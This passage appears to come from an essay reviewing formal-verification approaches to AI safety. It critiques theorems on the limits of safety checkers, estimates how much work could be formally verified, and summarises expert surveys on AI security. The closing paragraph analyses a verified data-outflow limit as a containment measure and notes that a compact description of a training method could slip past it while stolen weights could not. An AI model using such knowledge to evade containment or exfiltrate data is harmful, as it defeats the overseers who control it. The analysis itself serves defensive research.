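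Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable set of programs includes everything it must accept and nothing unsafe. His experiments also suggest that difficult programs are rare unless someone designs them. His methods settled the safety of 98.2 percent of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, with no errors, although results for such tiny programs are weak evidence about real software. The abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" is too strong, because the theorem shows only that not all safe programs can be cleared.

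The main theorems assume unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, so a checker can in principle settle questions about them, but it may take too long. If a program must finish within T steps, a checker that is always right needs roughly T steps for some programs, which is no faster than running them.

Hasan (2026) claims a different limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case that follows a policy once the cases have high enough Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a million coin tosses almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million repeated zeros.

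Hasan's theorem doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that a verifier can't prove the combined statement "this case follows the policy and its complexity is above n" when n is large. The difficulty comes from the claim about complexity, which a safety checker never needs to prove. Suppose a policy limits a car's speed to 127, and each record contains the speed as a number from 0 to 255 along with millions of random bits from a camera. The record is extremely complex, but a checker only has to read the speed. It can certify every record that follows the policy, and about half of all possible records do, so the example meets Hasan's assumption that such cases are plentiful.

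Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of relying on a universal verifier. But he already defines verification as the existence of such a proof, so if his conclusion were right, some cases would have no proof to attach.

Neither paper addresses the sceptics' main concern. Pérez-Acle treats the forbidden action as a specified event, not a model of harm, and Hasan takes the policy as given, so their theorems hold whether or not people agree about values.

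### How much work could be recast

One critic of Ammann's response to objections asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do if it were limited to tasks whose solutions people can formally verify. Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) is the nearest substitute for a breakdown by occupation, but it scores job tasks from 0 to 100 by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, not by whether they have been recast. Its criteria include whether a task has a verifiable reward and whether a computer can simulate its setting with few resources. It then combines the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks.

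This index could overstate or understate how formally checkable a task is. It allows for training on feedback from people or other AI systems, so a task may score well even if nobody can specify it formally. It gives zero to any task that requires a physical body, although a machine's speed or dose may have an exact and provable limit.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models automation as requiring that AI can do a task cheaply and that a person can afford to verify the result. The cost of verification includes the time during which an error could go unnoticed. A formal checker could reduce that cost, but a task can meet both conditions without a formal specification. For example, a person can verify a letter by reading it.

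For a few individual fields, there are figures that put an upper limit on the losses that proofs could prevent. ARIA's figure is 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, and following too closely causes 16.1 percent of car accidents in Germany. A proof could prevent all of those losses only if every system used it and all its assumptions held.

Any estimate for the whole economy would also depend on what we count, such as working hours or serious harm. Suppose a pharmacist spends 70 percent of her time checking prescriptions against written limits and the rest advising patients. If two-thirds of serious harm comes from patients who misunderstand her advice, formal checks could cover 70 percent of her hours but at most a third of the harm.

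A better study could randomly sample tasks from many jobs and ask two teams to specify each task independently. A solver could search for cases where the two specifications disagree, and people who do the job could say what both had missed. The result would still depend on how much time the teams had.

Researchers' claims about what is possible now are much narrower than "most work". *The Singapore Consensus*, which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. It says further work may help make such assurance practical, and the techniques it lists include proofs about AI-written code and about the measures that contain AI systems.

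For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure, and formal verification came ninth in importance. The proposed uses include isolating AI agents from one another, controlling which files they can reach, and proving that software an AI has rewritten still behaves like the original. The researchers write that formal verification "cannot eliminate all risks", and disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could benefit from the recommendation to use it.

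Another proposal is a verified limit on how much data an agent can send out of a network. This has most of the features that favour success, because a program can count bytes without judging what they mean. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, stealing them through that network would take at least 100 days. But a description of a valuable new training method might fit in a few pages, and the same limit would let it out in less than a second.
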